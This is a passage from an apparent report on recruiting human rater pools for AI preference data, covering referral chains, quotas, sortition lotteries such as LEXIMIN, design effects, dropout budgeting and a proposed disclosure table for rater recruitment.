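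Collective Constitutional AI came closer to letting participants make a decision. Its instructions told them that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and the researchers did train a model on the participants' principles. But the researchers built that model for a comparison, and they also chose the screening criteria for participants, the seed statements and the cut-off for including a statement.

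## Recruiting a pool that supports the claim made for it

The screening questions in Collective Constitutional AI ruled out some conclusions about Americans before anyone had voted. A developer planning a new pool has to make similar decisions early, and their order matters because each one limits the options for the next. The developer should first decide what claim the pool must support, then choose how people can join, limit dependence between recruits, decide which traits to record, and set money aside to recruit groups that don't turn up.

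### Starting with the claim

A claim that is useful for planning specifies the target population, the judgement and the precision the developer needs. Estimating a percentage to within five points either way takes about 384 independent people. A developer who expects referrals to produce a design effect of 5 would need 1,920. Needing so many people may be a good reason to make a smaller claim, such as that the pool includes people from every group the product serves.

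Whether referrals are acceptable also depends on the claim. They are a poor way to measure public opinion, because they reach only people who know somebody already in the pool. But they can work well for finding specialists or reaching people who ignore job advertisements. One drawback of fixing the claim early is that the company can't later describe a pool of specialists as typical users.

### Recruiting without referrals

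A survey organization's randomly recruited panel best supports a claim about the public. In Pew's comparison, such panels had less than half the error of opt-in samples. But they are expensive, and most people invited never join. Those who do join signed up for occasional short surveys, so they may not want to rate hundreds of answers.

Quotas are much cheaper. The developer decides how many people to admit from each group and closes a group when its places are full. This balances the pool in advance and avoids the loss of precision that comes with weighting. But recruiters can still fill each quota with the people who are easiest to find, as George Gallup's interviewers did, and the last few places may take a long time to fill.

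Citizens' assemblies bring members of the public together to advise on policy. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, then select members by lottery from those who volunteer, using quotas for traits such as age and education. The quotas usually give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. If eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel that needs one of each, each non-graduate has a 50% chance and each graduate has a 12.5% chance.

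With several overlapping quotas, many different lotteries are possible, and some are much less fair than others. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, compared two methods on data from ten assemblies. The older method picks people one at a time and avoids choices that seem likely to break a quota later. Their own method, LEXIMIN, builds a set of complete panels that meet every quota. It then sets each panel's probability so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has the highest chance possible, and draws one panel.

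In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance of selection would have been 6.4%. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while the newer method, LEXIMIN, gave everyone at least 2.6%. In nine of the ten assemblies, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance. People with certain combinations of traits were more likely to be in this position, which would be a serious fault in a pool that is supposed to cover every group.

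A data company could use the same approach by keeping applications open for a week and then choosing raters by lottery. This would remove the advantage of hearing about a job first, which helped well-connected workers on Mechanical Turk. The company would start later and have to turn away some qualified people at random.

A lottery among volunteers still leaves out everyone who didn't volunteer. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes volunteer pools as highly self-selected in both politics and demographics. Organizers also have to decide how many places a group without a quota should get. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing at random from all the panels that meet the quotas, so that the quotas alone determine that number.

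None of these routes works well for rare expertise. If one adult in 10,000 has the right specialty, a developer would need to send a million random invitations to reach 100 of them, even if nobody refused. Professional registers and membership lists can sometimes solve this, because the developer can draw names from them at random. Where no list exists, the developer may have to recruit through contacts. It should then start with specialists who trained and work in different places, test everyone's skill, and claim only that the pool has the expertise. If more people pass than the project needs, choosing among them at random keeps more variety than taking the top scorers.

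### Keeping referrals within limits

A cap on invitations stops one person's friends from filling a pool, but a single referral chain still can. If everyone can invite three people, one initial recruit can lead to more than 88,000 people in ten waves. With five invitations each, the total can exceed 12 million.

A company that uses referrals therefore also needs to cap the size of each referral tree. Suppose it wants 500 raters, and the judgements of people in the same tree have a correlation of 0.05. Three equal trees would provide about as much information as 54 independent raters, while 20 trees of 25 people would provide about as much as 227. With a cap, however, the company has to turn away willing recruits and find more seeds.

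*Respondent-Driven Sampling with Probability-Based Seeds* (Maslovskaya, Perfetti Villa and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the British research programme Survey Futures, describes a 2025 survey of people aged 18 to 24 in the UK. The researchers started the referral chains from a random sample, which should reach more parts of the population than the usual handful of volunteers. They drew these first recruits, or seeds, from a panel that the research institute NatCen recruits through surveys of randomly chosen addresses. They invited 820 panel members, about half of them aged 18 to 24. In all, 317 took part, 183 agreed to recruit others, and 49 brought in at least one person who completed the survey.

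Recruitment was slow at first, so the researchers raised the invitation limit from three per person to five and the rewards from £5 to £10. Recruitment then sped up so much that about two-fifths of the recruits joined in a single weekend. Three chains supplied 91.8% of the final 2,229 recruits, and the largest had 1,131 people.

Some of this growth broke the rules. People had shared survey links publicly on Reddit, and at least one post explained how to get past the age checks. The researchers found definite violations in only one of the three chains but thought the others were probably affected too. They asked all 2,047 recruits from these chains to confirm their dates of birth, and 1,544 replied. Of those, only 46% gave a date that matched the age they had first reported, another 46% gave a different age within the eligible range, and 7.5% gave one outside it.

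Maslovskaya and colleagues don't yet recommend the method for probability-based surveys. Choosing the seeds at random had little effect on the final sample, because nearly everyone in it descended from three of them. If the answers of any two people in the same chain had a correlation of 0.05, the 2,229 recruits would provide about as much information as 57 independent people, fewer than the 128 panel members aged 18 to 24 who had already answered the survey as seeds. Under the same assumption, capping each chain at 50 recruits would have left 332 people, equivalent to about 150 independent people if the smaller chains were similar in size.

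Only 6% of the people invited as seeds in the study started a chain. At that rate, a company would need to invite about 335 people to start 20 chains. Paid rating work might attract more recruiters than a short survey does.

The first people recruited, called seeds, should also be unconnected to one another. In 2024 Britain's Office for National Statistics tested smartphone referral among York residents, starting with six seeds whom a field researcher recruited in one public place in the city centre. Four of the seeds produced nearly all of the 807 eligible responses, and one chain of referrals supplied 42%. The estimates matched the census for sex but not for age. In *Accuracy of Respondent Driven Sampling estimates*, Sosenko (2025) suggests that the errors probably arose because people didn't choose at random whom to recruit.

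Researchers can take this choice away from recruiters by asking for a list of contacts and sampling from it at random. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants could give the names and phone numbers of up to ten other garment workers from their call logs, and received 10 taka (about 12 US cents) for each. Paying for names instead of completed interviews gave participants less reason to pick people who were likely to take part. The researchers called three contacts per participant, and later four. In one group they chose the contacts at random, and in the other they mainly called those the participant felt most comfortable referring.

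They also ran a simulation with 10,000 people, 70% of them women, and 76 seeds who were mostly young men. After 12 waves, the sample had 1,908 recruits when people chose contacts at random and 900 when they favoured contacts like themselves. Both samples moved toward the right mix of ages and sexes at a similar pace, with a slight advantage for random choice. The simulated people had two contacts on average and could recruit up to three, so most had little choice about whom to recruit. The simulation is therefore a weak test of random choice, and the large difference in sample size is surprising.

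The field results were modestly encouraging. Visokay and colleagues compared estimates of six characteristics, such as age and marriage, with a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers. With the tree bootstrap, the 95% intervals contained the 2017 figure for five characteristics when contacts were chosen at random and four when participants chose them. With the usual error estimates, the intervals contained it for one and zero characteristics, respectively. Using the tree bootstrap therefore improved coverage more than random choice did. The comparison may understate the benefit of random choice, because late in the study the researchers also called some randomly chosen contacts in the group where participants made the choice.

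All these results are for men. Women gave so few referrals that their chains died out, even after the researchers began following up every woman anyone named. In an earlier thesis on the same data, *Randomized Respondent Driven Sampling*, Visokay (2024) reports that the most common number of referrals from a woman was zero, although women make up roughly 60% to 80% of the workforce. Many women shared a phone with a male relative or went straight home after work, and some feared causing trouble for colleagues. Choosing referrals at random can't help when people have no contacts they are able or willing to name.

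A rating company could copy the method by drawing at random from the qualified contacts its members upload. But the contacts would not have agreed to this, and Visokay and colleagues advise against asking people in stigmatized groups for full lists of their contacts.

The company also has to decide when to stop recruiting. If it stops at a fixed number of people, the fastest chains take most of the places, as happened in the Survey Futures study. It could instead wait until the mix of recruits settles, but a mix that changes slowly can look settled too early. In the earlier example with strong homophily, group A's share starts at 100% and settles at 60%. If the company stopped once the share changed by less than two points between waves, it would stop at wave eight, with the share still at 74%. In chains that started in group B, group A's share would have reached only 39% by then. A better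 rule is to continue until chains with different starting points have similar mixes, though this makes the final size and cost of the pool hard to predict.

### Recording traits and reserving money

The developer should decide which traits to record before anyone starts work, because people who quit early can't answer later. It is useful to record traits with known population shares, experience with AI, how the person heard about the job and who referred them. Using the same question wording as a good national survey makes it possible to weight the sample later. Sosenko found that asking participants about the make-up of their own networks reduced the error for the trait they were asked about.

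Every extra question takes time and reduces privacy, and some people will refuse to answer. An anonymous survey reduces the privacy problem, but then nobody can match people's traits to their judgements, as happened with Anthropic's red-teamers in 2022. An outside organization could hold the personal details and give the developer only coded groups.

Some groups will still end up with fewer people than planned. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) shows that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, which can leave quotas unmet. Some organizers select a complete duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. A developer can also invite more people from groups that often drop out. To end up with 100 people from each group, it would need to recruit 125 from a group where 80% stay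 and 200 from a group where half stay.

It is safer to hold back part of the budget until the first results show who is missing. That money should pay for a different way of recruiting, since following up more women's referrals did not save the referral chains in Bangladesh. The ONS found seeds through two support organizations for its test among Gypsy, Roma and Traveller people. Its attempt to survey people who live on boats showed that referral works only if members of a group are in contact often enough. The drawbacks of holding money back are that it may go unspent and that a late search can delay the project.

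### A short disclosure form

A developer could publish five figures about a pool without naming anyone in it. The invented example below uses the earlier pool of 570 raters, 300 of whom came by referral.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Share recruited by each route | Referral: 53% of raters, 69% of judgements. Open application: 47% and 31% |
| Largest referral tree | 100 raters, who made 25% of the judgements |
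| Work done by the most active tenth | 55% of the judgements |
| Screening rates by group | 28% of applicants under 40 passed the interview, and 16% of those aged 40 or over |
| Effective sample size | About 175 for factual errors and 80 for tone |

The effective sample sizes assume that work was divided equally within the most active tenth of raters, and equally among the rest. The figure for tone also assumes that judgements within a referral tree have a correlation of 0.1, and that the other referred raters came through 20 trees that each did an equal share of the work. A developer should publish such assumptions with the figures, and merge any group so small that someone in it could be identified into a larger one.

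Current disclosure rules cover little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the researchers had changed many of the criteria. Three criteria concern data that people create or annotate. To meet them, companies have to name their main sources, publish the instructions, and describe pay, labour protections and any country with at least a quarter of the workers. A company whose workers were spread evenly over five countries could meet the last requirement without naming any of them. The original *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had seven criteria on data labour, including wages, employers and location.

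A company could therefore earn full marks on these three criteria without publishing any of the five figures. It could even earn the point for labour practices by stating that it doesn't know what they are. Google scored zero on all three, according to the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate it. That concern is reasonable for supplier names, but it is hard to see how an attacker could use the share of raters who came by referral.

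Datasheets for Datasets, a 2018 template for documenting datasets, includes questions about who collected the data, how they were paid and how any sample was drawn. Data statements, a template for language data published the same year, include the annotators' demographics. Neither template specifically requires dataset creators to report how large the referral trees were or how concentrated the work was among raters. Some datasets already come with more detail than the templates require. Readers can use the tables published with DICES, for example, to work out which groups lost the most raters to its quality filter.

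Most of the figures are easy to produce if someone has kept the records. When a developer buys preference data, the supplier usually owns those records, so the developer needs to require them in the contract before recruitment starts.
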